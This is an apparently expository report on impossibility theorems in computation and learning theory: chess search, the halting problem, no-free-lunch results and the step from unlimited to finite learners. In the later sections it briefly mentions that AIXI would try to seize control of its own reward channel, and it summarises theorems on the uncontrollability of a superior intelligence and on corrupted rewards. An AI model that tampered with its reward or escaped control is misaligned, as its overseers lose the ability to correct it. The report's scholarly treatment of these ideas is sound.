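# Impossibility Proofs for Unlimited Computation and What They Imply for Finite Learners

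## Learners, tasks and the meanings of unlimited computation

An impossibility proof for unlimited computation shows that some task is impossible for every learner, even one with all the time and memory it could use. Learning theory, logic, game theory and the theory of computation all contain such proofs. They interest people who study real machines because real machines have less computing power than unlimited ones, so it seems to follow that they can't do anything the unlimited ones can't. This inference is sometimes right. When it is wrong, it is usually because "unlimited", "task" or "cannot" meant one thing in the proof and another in the conclusion, so these terms need to be defined first.

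### The chess machine

According to History of Information, Edgar Allan Poe published an essay in April 1836 on the Turk, a chess-playing automaton he had seen exhibited in Richmond, Virginia, a few weeks before. Poe correctly concluded that a man sat inside it, but his reasoning was flawed. In the text printed in *The Works of Edgar Allan Poe, Volume 4*, he compares the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He argues that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the data, so an engineer can arrange wheels to carry out the steps. In chess, no move follows necessarily from the one before it, and the opponent's free choices would disrupt any fixed sequence built into the wheels. Poe therefore concluded that a mind directed the Turk, and thought this "susceptible of a mathematical demonstration, a priori". His argument doesn't depend on the machine's speed or memory, so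 if it were sound, it would rule out a mechanical chess player with any number of wheels.

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a machine of the kind that Poe had ruled out. It lists every legal move in the present position, every reply to each, and so on to the end of every possible game. Every game ends, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. The machine marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss, then works backward to find the best move now. The opponent's free will is no obstacle, because the machine has considered every move the opponent could make.

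Shannon also explained why it would be impractical to build. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves a side, the tree has some $10^{120}$ variations. He estimated that a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years for its first move, though the division gives about $10^{106}$. A "dictionary" with the right move for each possible position would save the time but need roughly $10^{43}$ entries. He therefore proposed looking a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions by a rough formula in which a queen counts for nine pawns, aiming only for tolerably good chess.

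By IBM's account, its *Deep Blue*, a descendant of that idea, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997 while evaluating 200 million positions a second. Even if each evaluation had covered a whole variation, the full tree would have taken about $10^{104}$ years. Deep Blue's task was to beat the best human player under tournament clocks, which is different from the task of Shannon's unlimited machine.

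Poe also argued that a true machine would win every game, because winning them all is no harder in principle than winning one. Shannon called this a non sequitur. The claim is plainly false for a physical machine but close to true for an unlimited one, because the search that finds one good move finds the best move in every position. A machine that could complete this search would never spoil a won or drawn position. It might still only draw, since Shannon took the record of master games to suggest that the opening position is a draw.

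Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)*, a page on a website about mathematics and AI alignment, draws two lessons from this history. People can know how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power and still be 47 years away from a working program. And someone who cannot solve it with infinite computing power "definitely can't solve it using bounded computing power". This "can't" describes a person who lacks an idea, as Poe did when he lacked the idea of a search tree and mistook that for a proof of impossibility. In an actual impossibility proof, "can't" applies to every possible learner, including those nobody has thought of.

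### Learner, task and success criterion

In this report, a learner is any rule that takes data and returns a prediction, a hypothesis or an action. A task consists of a set of possible environments, the information the learner receives, and a success criterion.

Take a predictor of bits. A source emits zeros and ones without end, and before each new bit the predictor, which has seen all the earlier ones, names the next. The environments are the infinite sequences that the source might emit. The information is the string so far, with no hint about the source. For the success criterion there are several candidates. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, counts a predictor $p$ as able to learn a sequence $x_1x_2x_3\ldots$ if it makes no more mistakes from some point on:

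$$\exists m\ \forall n \ge m:\quad p(x_1 \ldots x_n) = x_{n+1}.$$

Nobody has to know when $m$ has been reached. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) lets the predictor give probabilities and requires the probability it assigns to the actual next bit to converge to 1. An engineer would probably want a different criterion, such as an error rate below 5% over the first million bits.

Whether a predictor learns depends heavily on the set of environments, even when the criterion for learning is fixed. For example, by Legg's criterion, a predictor that always answers 0 learns every sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however complicated its beginning, but never learns the alternating sequence 010101...

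A task requires a single learner to succeed in all the environments in the set. Every sequence that a program can generate has some predictor that gets it right, since the generating program can be run one bit ahead. But no single computable predictor gets all such sequences right.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

"That a computer could run" needs a definition, and Turing (1936) supplied the standard one in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, reads one square at a time, and is always in one of finitely many internal states. Its state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Norton's lecture notes, *Paradoxes of Impossibility*, give a program that adds 4 and 3. The tape starts with four A's, a blank and three A's. The machine erases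 the first A, moves right until it meets the blank, and writes an A there, leaving seven A's on the tape.

A Turing machine does very little at each step, but it is very powerful because its tape never runs out and it can take any finite number of steps. According to the Church–Turing thesis, it can compute whatever any purely mechanical method can. Nobody can prove this because "mechanical method" is an informal notion, but Norton reports that no one has found a counterexample since the 1930s.

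A function pairs each input with one output. It is computable if some Turing machine, given any input, eventually stops with the right output. Most functions from whole numbers to whole numbers are not computable. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many of these functions to number this way.

The best-known uncomputable function solves the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will ever stop on a given input. Norton's version is a universal crash detector, software that would warn of any program about to freeze. Running the program answers the question only if the program stops; otherwise the watcher waits forever. No other method works for every program either, because a programmer could use a perfect detector to build a program that stops exactly when the detector reports that it will not. Textbooks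 usually credit the result to Turing, but *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) points out that neither the term "halting problem" nor this proof appears in his work. Turing proved that no general process can determine which machines go on printing digits forever, or whether a program will ever print a given symbol. The second of these problems is equivalent to the halting problem.

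A machine can still give a weaker kind of answer. It can guess "never stops" and change the guess if the program stops. The guesses always settle on the truth, but there is no general way to tell when they have settled. Answers that can be reached this way are called *limit-computable*. Legg's criterion for prediction is similar because its point $m$ is also unknown.

### From arbitrary functions to physical computers

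Learners form a ladder on which each rung includes everything beneath it, at least while no learner uses randomness or outside help.

In the broadest sense of unlimited computation, a learner can be any mathematical function from data to answers, even one that nothing could carry out. Sterkenburg defines a predictor this broadly, as any function from finite strings of bits to probabilities.

Turing machines with an oracle come below it. An oracle is an imagined device that answers questions no Turing machine can answer on its own, such as whether a given program halts. Norton observes that the rule against completing infinitely many steps is a physical restriction, not a logical one. General relativity describes spacetimes in which a calculator could carry out infinitely many steps while an observer waits a finite time for the results.

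Ordinary Turing machines without a time limit come next. Below them are polynomial-time machines, whose number of steps stays within some fixed power of the input length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Theorists use polynomial time as their working definition of "feasible", though it is a rough one, since it also allows $n^{100}$ steps.

Physical computers are the most limited. Norton notes that for any of them, some addition problem is too long for its memory. Arbital's *Unphysically large finite computer* puts the whole universe's capacity at perhaps a googol ($10^{100}$) computations. That estimate rules out searching Shannon's tree of $10^{120}$ chess variations, but it doesn't rule out solving chess another way. The same position appears in enormous numbers of variations, so a search that worked backward through the $10^{43}$ or so positions, treating each one once for every value of the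 fifty-move count, would take far fewer than a googol computations. It would still be infeasible on any computer that people know how to build.

### Three reasons for failure

A learner may fail because the data do not determine the answer, however much computation it has. This is called *informational impossibility*. For example, after a thousand tosses of a fair coin, the next toss is still equally likely to be heads or tails, so every rule for guessing it from past tosses is right half the time on average.

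*Uncomputability* is a different problem, in which the answer is fixed but no Turing machine produces it on every input. Legg mentions the halting sequence as one that no algorithm can predict. In a numbering of all programs, bit $i$ of this sequence is 1 if program $i$ halts and 0 if it does not. The set of environments has one member, so there is no uncertainty about the source. A predictor at the top of the ladder can be any function, including the one that returns the correct bits, so it succeeds trivially.

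A problem is *intractable* if an algorithm for it exists but takes too long. Suppose a generator of the kind used in ciphers stretches a secret $k$-bit key into an endless stream of bits. A predictor without a time limit can try all $2^k$ keys and use the first one that fits the bits seen so far. At $k = 256$ that means about $10^{77}$ keys. Nobody knows a predictor that beats chance by a useful margin on well-designed generators in time polynomial in $k$, but nobody has proved that none exists. Intractability claims often depend on unproved assumptions of this kind, unlike proofs of uncomputability.

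### What "impossible with unlimited computation" can mean

Now put one task to the whole ladder: learn, by Legg's criterion, every sequence that a program can generate.

A function that need not be computable can predict every computable sequence with only finitely many mistakes. It lists all computable sequences and always predicts with the first one that agrees with the data so far. Each mistake rules out at least one sequence, so if the true sequence is $k$th in the list, the predictor makes at most $k-1$ mistakes. Sterkenburg describes a probabilistic analogue, a weighted average over all computable probability measures, whose predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever the source follows one of those measures.

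No Turing machine can produce the list, because it would have to separate the programs that print forever from those that eventually stop printing. A machine with a halting oracle can get around this by asking, before it uses a program for prediction number $n+1$, whether that program ever prints $n+1$ bits. The machine eventually discards programs that stop printing or disagree with the data, and from then on its predictions are right.

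The task is impossible without the oracle. Legg proves, by a diagonal argument, that for every computable predictor, even one with unlimited time, storage and data, there is a computable sequence on which it is wrong at every step. So the claim "no learner with unlimited computing power can learn every computable sequence" is a theorem if an unlimited learner is a program, and false if it is any function or a machine with a halting oracle.

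The level of the ladder at which learning fails depends on the task. The table shows this level for five other tasks, where success always means making no mistakes from some point on.

| Sequences to learn | Any function | Turing machine with a halting oracle | Turing machine | Polynomial-time machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every binary sequence | no | no | no | no |
| The halting sequence for machines that have a halting oracle | yes | no | no | no |
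| Every computable sequence | yes | yes | no | no |
| Every primitive-recursive sequence | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Every sequence whose $n$th bit one program finds within $n^2$ steps | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The proof for the top row uses no theory of computation. For any function used as a predictor, there is a sequence in which every term is the opposite of what the function predicts, and the set of environments here includes that sequence. The proof for the row below applies the halting argument to programs that use an oracle. An oracle that decides which ordinary programs halt cannot decide which programs using that oracle halt.

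A primitive-recursive program fixes the number of rounds of each loop before the loop begins, so it always stops. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) treats primitive-recursive predictors as a separate class within the computable ones. A Turing machine can list all primitive-recursive programs, so the rule of following the first one that fits works without an oracle. A polynomial-time predictor fails on this task because the sequence that reverses each of its predictions is also primitive-recursive. It succeeds on the task in the last row. After $n$ bits it tries only the first $n$ programs and stops each one when its time allowance runs out, which takes on the order of $n^4$ steps, and the right program is eventually among those tried.

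The table has no column for physical computers because its criterion concerns behavior "from some point on", and a machine that wears out has no such behavior. Any claim about such a machine needs a criterion that a finite run can meet. Results for the finite and unlimited cases can differ drastically. Norton stresses that every task with finitely many inputs and outputs is computable, because a program can contain all the answers. Some program of modest size even gets the first million bits of the halting sequence right, although no general procedure can write such a program for every length.

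## The argument from unlimited to limited learners, and its premises

If no resident of Norway is over 120 years old, no resident of Oslo is. The step from unlimited learners to finite ones has the same form. Let $A$ and $B$ be classes of learners with $B \subseteq A$. Write the success criterion $C$ separately from the rest of the task, $T$. The *inclusion argument* is then:

$$\text{if no learner in } A \text{ meets } C \text{ on } T, \text{ then no learner in } B \text{ meets } C \text{ on } T.$$

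Proof: suppose some learner $L$ in $B$ meets $C$ on $T$. Since $B \subseteq A$, $L$ is also in $A$, which contradicts the assumption.

If a learner in $B$ meets the criterion, then some learner in $A$ does too, because every learner in $B$ is also in $A$. But a success in $A$ implies nothing about $B$, as Shannon's perfect chess player shows, since no physical computer could run it. A failure throughout $B$ also implies nothing about $A$. For example, no polynomial-time predictor learns every primitive-recursive sequence, but a slower Turing machine does.

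### Five premises

Nobody disputes the logic, so when the argument goes wrong, the fault lies in how someone has applied it. Informal uses tend to leave out five conditions:

1. The finite learner belongs to the class that the theorem covers.
2. The environments are the same, including any opponents in them.
3. The success criterion is the same.
4. The learner receives the same information.
5. The theorem covers every learner in the class, not one ideal method.

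The conditions on environments, criterion and information are stricter than necessary, because the argument still holds after any change that makes the finite learner's task harder. A learner that succeeds in a larger set of environments also succeeds in the original set, and one that meets a stricter criterion also meets the original one. If a learner succeeds with less information, a learner in $A$ could imitate it by ignoring the extra information, as long as $A$ contains learners that can do so. Only changes that make the task easier, such as weaker opponents, a looser criterion or an extra hint, can invalidate the argument.

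Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, uses the argument openly. In his model, $N$ agents, some human and some AI, exchange messages about $M$ objectives until, with high probability, their estimates of each objective differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The agents are fully rational, have unlimited computing power and receive every message intact. If agreement is hard even for them, he reasons, then practical settings "can only be harder". He proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every protocol needs on the order of

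$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits of communication, so doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the bound.

Most of the premises hold here. The bound covers every protocol, deterministic or randomized. Less computing power makes the class of agents smaller, and noise leaves them with less information, so the bound still holds under both changes. But "can only be harder" is too strong in one respect, because the bound concerns objectives and beliefs chosen to be difficult, and a real group of agents may never have beliefs like those. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, cites a result of Scott Aaronson's that shows how much the agents' beliefs can matter. Two agents who start from the same prior beliefs need only on the order of $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages to agree within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, however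 many states the world can be in.

Without shared priors, the number of messages Nayebi's protocol needs grows in proportion to the number of states, $D$. He also proves a lower bound that contains $D$, but only for protocols in which each bit shifts the likelihoods by at most a constant factor and the agents first build a common prior in one particular way. Agents using other protocols are still subject to the general bound, but that bound does not contain $D$.

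The fifth premise distinguishes a lower bound from a report that something failed. *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds*, a set of notes on statistical testing, contrasts calculating how often one particular test errs with a lower bound, which is a claim that every test given $n$ samples, including tests nobody has invented, errs at least some fraction of the time.

Opponents are easy to overlook when checking the second premise. AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions by averaging over all computable environments, does reasonably well in every one of them under some assumptions. But AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of these environments can contain a second AIXI. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the agent as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment. A finite agent, by contrast, often shares its environment with others about as capable as itself. Limits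 on opponents can also help a learner or its allies. Much of cryptography, for example, depends on eavesdroppers having limited computing power.

### Two worlds with the same data

A small example shows what each premise contributes. A closed box holds one ball, either red or blue. The learner must name the color from a photograph of the box, which looks the same either way. To succeed, the learner must have a low probability of error both when the ball is red and when it is blue.

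Suppose the learner answers "red" with probability $q$. In the blue world it errs with probability $q$, and in the red world with probability $1-q$. The two add up to 1, so

$$\max(q,\,1-q) \ge \tfrac12 .$$

A learner that outputs "red" 70% of the time errs 30% of the time in the red world and 70% in the blue one. Tossing a fair coin gives an error rate of 1/2 in both, which is the lowest possible worst-case error. The impossibility is purely informational. The proof makes no assumption about computing power, so it covers any function, with or without randomness, and therefore all more limited learners.

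Now change one thing at a time. The sensor readings in the table are independent of one another.

| Change | Smallest achievable error in the worse world |
|---|---|
| More speed, more memory or a halting oracle | 0.5 |
| The learner has no source of randomness | 1 |
| Every box holds a red ball | 0 |
| A sensor that is right 80% of the time reads the box once | 0.2 |
| The same sensor reads it three times | 0.104 |
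| The same sensor reads it eleven times | 0.012 |
| The learner may decline to answer, and only a wrong color counts as an error | 0 |

Without randomness, the learner gives one fixed answer to the photograph and is certain to be wrong in one world. It is therefore a true theorem that every deterministic learner fails completely in some world. The theorem doesn't cover a finite learner that flips a coin, which halves the worst-case chance of error. Randomness also helps in calibrated forecasting, where randomized forecasters can succeed although every deterministic one fails. It stops helping if the person who fills the box knows in advance how the coin will land, because they can then make the learner err every time.

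Allowing a learner to answer "I don't know" changes the test but leaves the learner the same. Much of the dispute over theorems that language models must hallucinate is about whether that answer counts as a failure.

The sensor supplies information, and a standard inequality gives the best error that any learner can achieve with it. Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the distributions of the data in the two worlds. Their *total variation distance*, $d$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. Scarlett, in *Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning*, uses the inequality $|P_0[E]-P_1[E]| \le d$ as the starting point of Le Cam's method, a way of proving lower bounds by comparing two possible worlds. Let $E$ be the event that the learner answers "world 1", counting any coin tosses as part of the data. Then its two error probabilities add up to

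$$P_0[E] + \bigl(1-P_1[E]\bigr) \ge 1-d,$$

and the larger of them is at least $(1-d)/2$. With identical photographs $d=0$, and the bound is 1/2. One reading from the 80% sensor gives $d = 0.8-0.2 = 0.6$ and a bound of 0.2, which a learner reaches by simply repeating the reading.

A proof that one ideal method fails implies nothing about finite learners in general, because a different method may succeed. The box gives an example. Suppose a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for each world and updates it by the rules of probability, believes beforehand that 95% of boxes hold a red ball and gets one sensor reading. If the sensor shows blue, the weight on red is $0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.19$ and the weight on blue is $0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.04$, so the learner still answers "red". It therefore answers "red" whatever the sensor shows and is always wrong in the blue world, even with unlimited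 computing power. A crude device that repeats the reading errs 20% of the time in either world. If the criterion is an error of at most 25% in each world, the device succeeds and the Bayesian learner fails. The Bayesian learner still does better by its own standard, which is average error over boxes. If 95% of boxes really do hold red balls, it errs on 5% of them, while the device errs on 20%.

### Which comes first, the learner or the environment

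"No learner succeeds in every environment" is a weaker claim than it sounds. It has the form

$$\forall L\ \exists E:\ L \text{ fails in } E,$$

which means that each learner has an environment that defeats it, perhaps a different one for each. A stronger claim puts the environment first:

$$\exists E\ \forall L:\ L \text{ fails in } E.$$

Here a single environment defeats every learner. The inclusion argument carries both claims down to finite learners, but they have very different consequences there.

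The box example supports only the weaker claim, because some learner succeeds in each world. The rule "always say red" is perfect in the red world, and likewise for blue. But if a fair coin determines which ball goes into each box, every learner is wrong half the time in that one environment.

The no-free-lunch theorem of learning theory also has the weaker form. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof that for every learning algorithm that sorts examples into two classes, there is a distribution of data on which it fails. Ben David (2024) describes the rule that defeats the algorithm as "perfectly predictable". A different learner, built with that rule in mind, would have no trouble with it. So a finite learner fails on some distribution, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the learner to meet that distribution in practice. It therefore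 offers almost no guidance to someone choosing a learner for one known environment.

When a single environment defeats every learner in a class, switching to another learner in that class does not help. Such results are rarer. If learners can be any function, the environment must involve chance or contain something the learner cannot observe. For a narrower class, one fixed sequence can defeat every learner, as the halting sequence does for Turing machines.

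Sample size adds a third quantifier. Suppose a factory machine is either sound or makes one defective part in every $k$ on average, where $k$ is unknown. An inspector watches $n$ parts and says "sound" or "faulty". With $n = 1{,}000$ and $k = 1{,}000{,}000$, a faulty machine has about a 0.1% chance of producing a defect in the sample. By Le Cam's bound, the inspector's error probability is then above 0.499 for at least one of the two machines. The same problem arises for any larger $n$ if $k$ is large enough, so no single sample size works for every machine. For any one faulty machine, however, the inspector can make the error as small as desired by watching enough parts. An inspector who says "sound" until a defect appears has, after ten million parts, about one chance in 22,000 of still being wrong about the machine with $k = 1{,}000{,}000$.

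Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, study this difference for learners that classify labelled examples. They assume that some rule in a known class $\mathcal H$ fits the data with arbitrarily small error. The usual theory, called PAC learning (for "probably approximately correct"), asks for one error bound that holds for every distribution of data. The best such bound is of order

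$$\min\left(\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H)}{n},\,1\right),$$

where the VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H)$, is the size of the largest set of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. If it is infinite, the worst-case error never falls toward zero. The opponent in this theory chooses the distribution after learning the sample size. Bousquet and colleagues instead fix the distribution and let the sample grow, with constants that may differ from one distribution to another. They prove that, apart from some trivial cases, every class then has one of just three optimal rates: the error falls exponentially, or in proportion to $1/n$, or arbitrarily slowly. Some classes that are not PAC learnable at all have the exponential rate.

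Universal lower bounds are harder to prove than PAC lower bounds, because the learner has to keep failing on one fixed distribution at infinitely many sample sizes. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) states both definitions for a seller who doesn't know the distribution of buyers' valuations. The bad distribution may change with the sample size only in the PAC version.

Which version matters to a finite learner depends on what someone wants to know. Bousquet and colleagues argue that in practice the data usually come from one source and users can collect as much as they like, which favors the universal version. But a learner with a fixed amount of data can't benefit from a guarantee that its error will eventually fall, and anyone who needs a guarantee before the data arrive needs the uniform version. A learner can't always achieve the best rates of both kinds. *Reconciling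 Universal and Uniform Learning with $Q$-Aggregation* (2026) works out the exact trade-off between exponential universal rates and the best uniform rates in the setting it studies.

### How far up the ladder a theorem reaches

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than forty impossibility theorems and conjectures that bear on AI. They sort the list by whether each entry concerns formal systems or systems that learn from data, and by which of five mechanisms causes the failure: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, tradeoffs or intractability. In their view, all five come from a mismatch in size, such as that between finite experience and infinitely many possible explanations.

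The inclusion argument applies differently to each of these categories. In indistinguishability, different causes produce the same data, so no function of the data can identify the cause. Tradeoffs also limit every function. The best-known example, Arrow's theorem, shows that no voting rule meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions, because the conditions contradict each other. In the induction category, too many explanations fit the data so far, but more data may narrow them down. The deduction category includes the theorems of Gödel and Turing. Turing's results also apply to physical computers if the criterion is still a correct answer for every input, but not to machines with a suitable oracle. Intractability theorems are about learners with limited resources, and nothing extends them to unlimited learners.

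Brcic and Yampolskiy warn that some theorems "have implicit assumptions that limit application", and several of their examples depend on one of the five premises. One theorem on their list is that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a superhuman system. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that its proof allows for occasional predictions that are imperfect but good enough, so prediction may be possible under a looser criterion. Another is that humanity cannot safely control a superior intelligence. Its proof covers only explicit control, in which the system takes orders literally, and they observe that it would apply just as well to controlling a human being, or oneself. A third is that an agent cannot overcome corrupted reward signals, but simplifying assumptions about the environment and enough cross-checking of rewards can avert the problem. These limits don't make the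 theorems false, but they do make a title such as "uncontrollability" a poor guide to what a finite system can or can't do.

### The case for starting with unlimited computation

Some researchers study learners that nobody could build. Nate Soares defended the practice in *MIRI's Approach* (2015), an essay about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI. He asks the reader to imagine programming a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, though nobody knew how to write such a program.

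The known brute-force method treats every Turing machine up to some size as a hypothesis about the world. It discards those that disagree with the observations, favors the simpler ones that remain, and picks the actions they predict will lead to a high score. This works when the machine receives a score from its environment. A machine built to make diamonds receives no score, so it must find carbon atoms within its hypotheses, but the method uses only the hypotheses' predictions, not their internal structure. Soares concluded that researchers lacked the necessary conceptual tools and that more hardware would not provide them.

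This argument, like the lesson Arbital draws from the chess machine, is about what people know, but it has the same logic as the inclusion argument. Anyone who knew a practical solution would also know an unlimited one, because the practical program would also run on the Jupiter-sized computer.

The Arbital page *unbounded analysis* adds some practical reasons. When an ideal agent is fully specified, no one can answer a criticism of it by saying they meant something else. For example, once Marcus Hutter had defined AIXI, critics could point out that it would try to seize control of its own reward channel. More capable agents may also have fewer quirks. Early chess programs had odd habits from their particular algorithms, whereas modern ones seem to human onlookers simply to make good moves. Finally, small programs that run today are often poorly suited to studying problems expected only in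 much more advanced systems.

The same page distinguishes unlimited computing power from what it calls "unrealism", such as an agent that knows its environment perfectly, or an environment that waits while the agent thinks. Such assumptions usually help the agent. An agent that fails with this help would also fail without it, provided nothing else has changed, but an agent that succeeds with the help may depend on it.

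In the comments on Soares's essay, one reader suggested that a great deal of computing power might make a problem harder. Soares replied that the owner of a large computer "can always just… not use it", so that at worst the problem becomes no easier. This is the inclusion argument, and it is correct when only the learner's power grows. Another commenter described a case in which everyone's power grows. If two agents can both run for any finite number of steps, neither can fully work out what the other will do, and the theorist ends up with "a bunch of paradox theorems" that strictly finite agents might not face. Soares's reply doesn't answer this objection, because the other agent has also become more powerful. A third commenter accepted that extra power does no harm in itself but thought that assuming it could lead researchers to study the wrong questions. AIXI can use a single exact model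 of the world, but real systems have to switch between rough models, so they may never face the question of how to find carbon atoms in the one true model.

One of the defenders' main examples is the problem of "tiling agents", which asks how an agent could approve a successor that shares its goals without predicting everything the successor will do. Letting the agent simulate its successor exactly avoids the problem, but only by requiring the agent to be larger than its successor, so each generation would be weaker than the last. Researchers therefore studied agents that search for proofs about their successors in first-order logic, with no limit on the length of the search, and found that they still could not solve the problem. *unbounded analysis* grants that the difficulty may be "an artifact of the logical setup" and may not trouble agents that reason with probabilities, but it challenges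 critics to show how probabilistic reasoning solves the problem. That is a fair way to direct research, but it does not establish the first premise of the inclusion argument, because even a proof that no logic-based agent can approve its successor would not cover a finite agent that accepts a 99% chance of being right.

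## Limits set by the evidence: no-free-lunch theorems and inferring preferences

The inclusion argument is strongest when the data do not determine the answer, as with the ball in the closed box. No-free-lunch theorems extend this reasoning to learning from examples, and related results extend it to inferring people's preferences from their behavior.

### Four objects and sixteen labellings

Each of four objects, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, has a label of 0 or 1. One of the $2^4 = 16$ possible labellings is chosen uniformly at random. A learner sees the labels of $a$ and $b$ and has to guess the other two.

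Say it sees 0 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. Four of the sixteen labellings fit, one for each way of labelling $c$ and $d$, and all four are equally likely. A learner that guesses 0 for both objects does as follows:

| True labels of $c$ and $d$ | Errors |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 |

On average it makes one error in two guesses. A learner with different guesses gets the same error counts in a different order, and nothing changes if $a$ and $b$ have other labels. So every learner errs on half the unseen objects on average. Choosing the guesses by coin toss doesn't help, because every outcome of the tosses gives a fixed pair of guesses.

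A deterministic learner chooses one of four answers for each of the four pairs of labels it might see, so there are $4^4 = 256$ such learners. Each makes no errors on four of the sixteen labellings, one error on eight and two errors on four. A deterministic learner with a halting oracle would still be one of these 256, so the same error counts would apply to it.

In this single environment, no learner can do better than chance on average at labelling the two unseen objects, because the labelling is drawn fairly, just as a fair coin decided which ball went into the box. For each fixed labelling, however, some learner gets both objects right.

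The result no longer holds when the learner knows something about the labels. Suppose the objects stand in a row, the labels change at most once along the row, from 0 to 1, and the learner sees the labels at the two ends. Only five labellings are now possible: 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111. If the end labels match, the middle labels must be the same as them. If they differ, the learner can guess 0 for $b$ and 1 for $c$, which gives no errors for 0011 and one error for each of the other two labellings. If all five labellings are equally likely, the learner makes two errors in ten guesses, an average error of 20% instead of 50%.

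### Training sets smaller than half the domain

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give the general theorem, the one that Hirata later checked by computer. Let $X$ be the set of all possible examples. Let $A$ be any learner that takes $m$ labelled examples and returns a rule for labelling all of $X$, where $m < |X|/2$. Then there is a distribution $\mathcal D$ of labelled examples for which some rule makes no errors at all, and yet

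$$\Pr_{S \sim \mathcal D^m}\left[L_{\mathcal D}(A(S)) \ge \tfrac18\right] \ge \tfrac17 .$$

Here $S$ is the training set and $L_{\mathcal D}$ is the probability that a rule mislabels a fresh example.

The proof is the four-object argument on a larger scale. Pick $2m$ examples from $X$ and draw $m$ training examples from them uniformly at random, so that at least $m$ of the $2m$ remain unseen. Consider all $2^{2m}$ ways of labelling the examples. For any unseen example, pair off the labellings that differ only there. Both labellings in a pair give the learner the same training data, so it makes the same guess, which is right for one and wrong for the other. Averaged over all labellings, its error on the unseen examples is therefore 1/2. These make up at least half of the examples, so the overall average error is at least 1/4. Some labelling must be at least as bad as the average, and $\mathcal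 D$ is the uniform distribution over the $2m$ examples with that labelling.

The bound on the average error also gives a bound on the probability of a large error. Let $q$ be the probability that the error rate is at least 1/8, a threshold chosen for convenience. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the average is at most $q + (1-q)/8$. For this to reach 1/4, $q$ must be at least 1/7.

Real training sets nearly always satisfy the size condition. There are $2^{400}$, or about $10^{120}$, black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels, too many for anyone to label even half. If the domain is infinite, the condition holds for every $m$, so no amount of data guarantees low error for a learner that must allow for every labelling. Gold's theorem, about learning a language from example sentences, also holds for arbitrary functions.

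### What the theorems rule out

David Wolpert, who published the first no-free-lunch theorems for this kind of learning in the 1990s, drew from them the much stronger conclusion that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. If so, cross-validation, a standard method that tests candidate rules on data held back from training and keeps the best, would do no better on average than "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) extends this conclusion to scientists. A scientist who chooses among favorite algorithms is in effect another algorithm, so there is no a priori reason to prefer one scientist's hypothesis to another's.

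In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) reject the equivalence but keep a weaker statement. In their example, a predictor guesses on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible predictors, and every predictor is perfect on one history, wrong every time on another, wrong once on three and wrong twice on three. Concluding from this count that the predictors are "equivalent on average" requires giving all eight histories the same weight. But equal weights make each morning independent of the ones before, so the past contains no information about the future. On this view, Wolpert's average assumes a world in which learning is impossible, so it is no surprise that all methods do equally badly there.

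Wolpert answered that other weightings favor algorithm $A$ over $B$ as often as they favor $B$ over $A$, so anyone who relies on an algorithm must show that the real world's weighting suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert asks his critics to justify their weighting but offers no good justification for his own. They also doubt that a probability distribution over all possible learning situations means anything. If it describes someone's beliefs, choosing that distribution needs as much defense as choosing any other, and there is little reason to think that a physical process generates learning situations at random.

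The equivalence also depends on the success criterion. Wolpert counts errors only on examples outside the training set, whereas most learning theory counts errors on all examples. In the four-object task, a learner that repeats the two labels it saw errs on a quarter of the four objects on average. A learner that reverses those labels errs on three quarters, although both learners have the same average error on $c$ and $d$.

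It is still true that no algorithm that takes only data does well in every situation where some other algorithm does. But this does not make all algorithms equally good, as shown by results from Gordon Belot on predicting infinite binary sequences, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite. For each computable predictor, another succeeds in every situation where the first does and in some where the first fails, so some predictors are strictly better than others, but none is best. Each predictor also has an "evil twin" that fails in every situation where the predictor succeeds.

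Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that many standard algorithms take a second input besides the data. Empirical risk minimization, for example, takes a set of candidate rules, called a model, and returns the candidate with the fewest errors on the training data. Learning theorists can prove that this method does about as well as the best candidate if the model is not too rich for the amount of data. The list of five labellings in the row example is such a model. The guarantee depends on the model, so whoever supplies the model has to justify it for the problem at hand, but nobody has to show that the universe as a whole is suited to learning. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) reaches a similar practical conclusion, that "the only chance for learning is to exclude such artificial cases".

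No amount of computing power frees a learner from having to favor some labellings over others.

### One policy, many preferences
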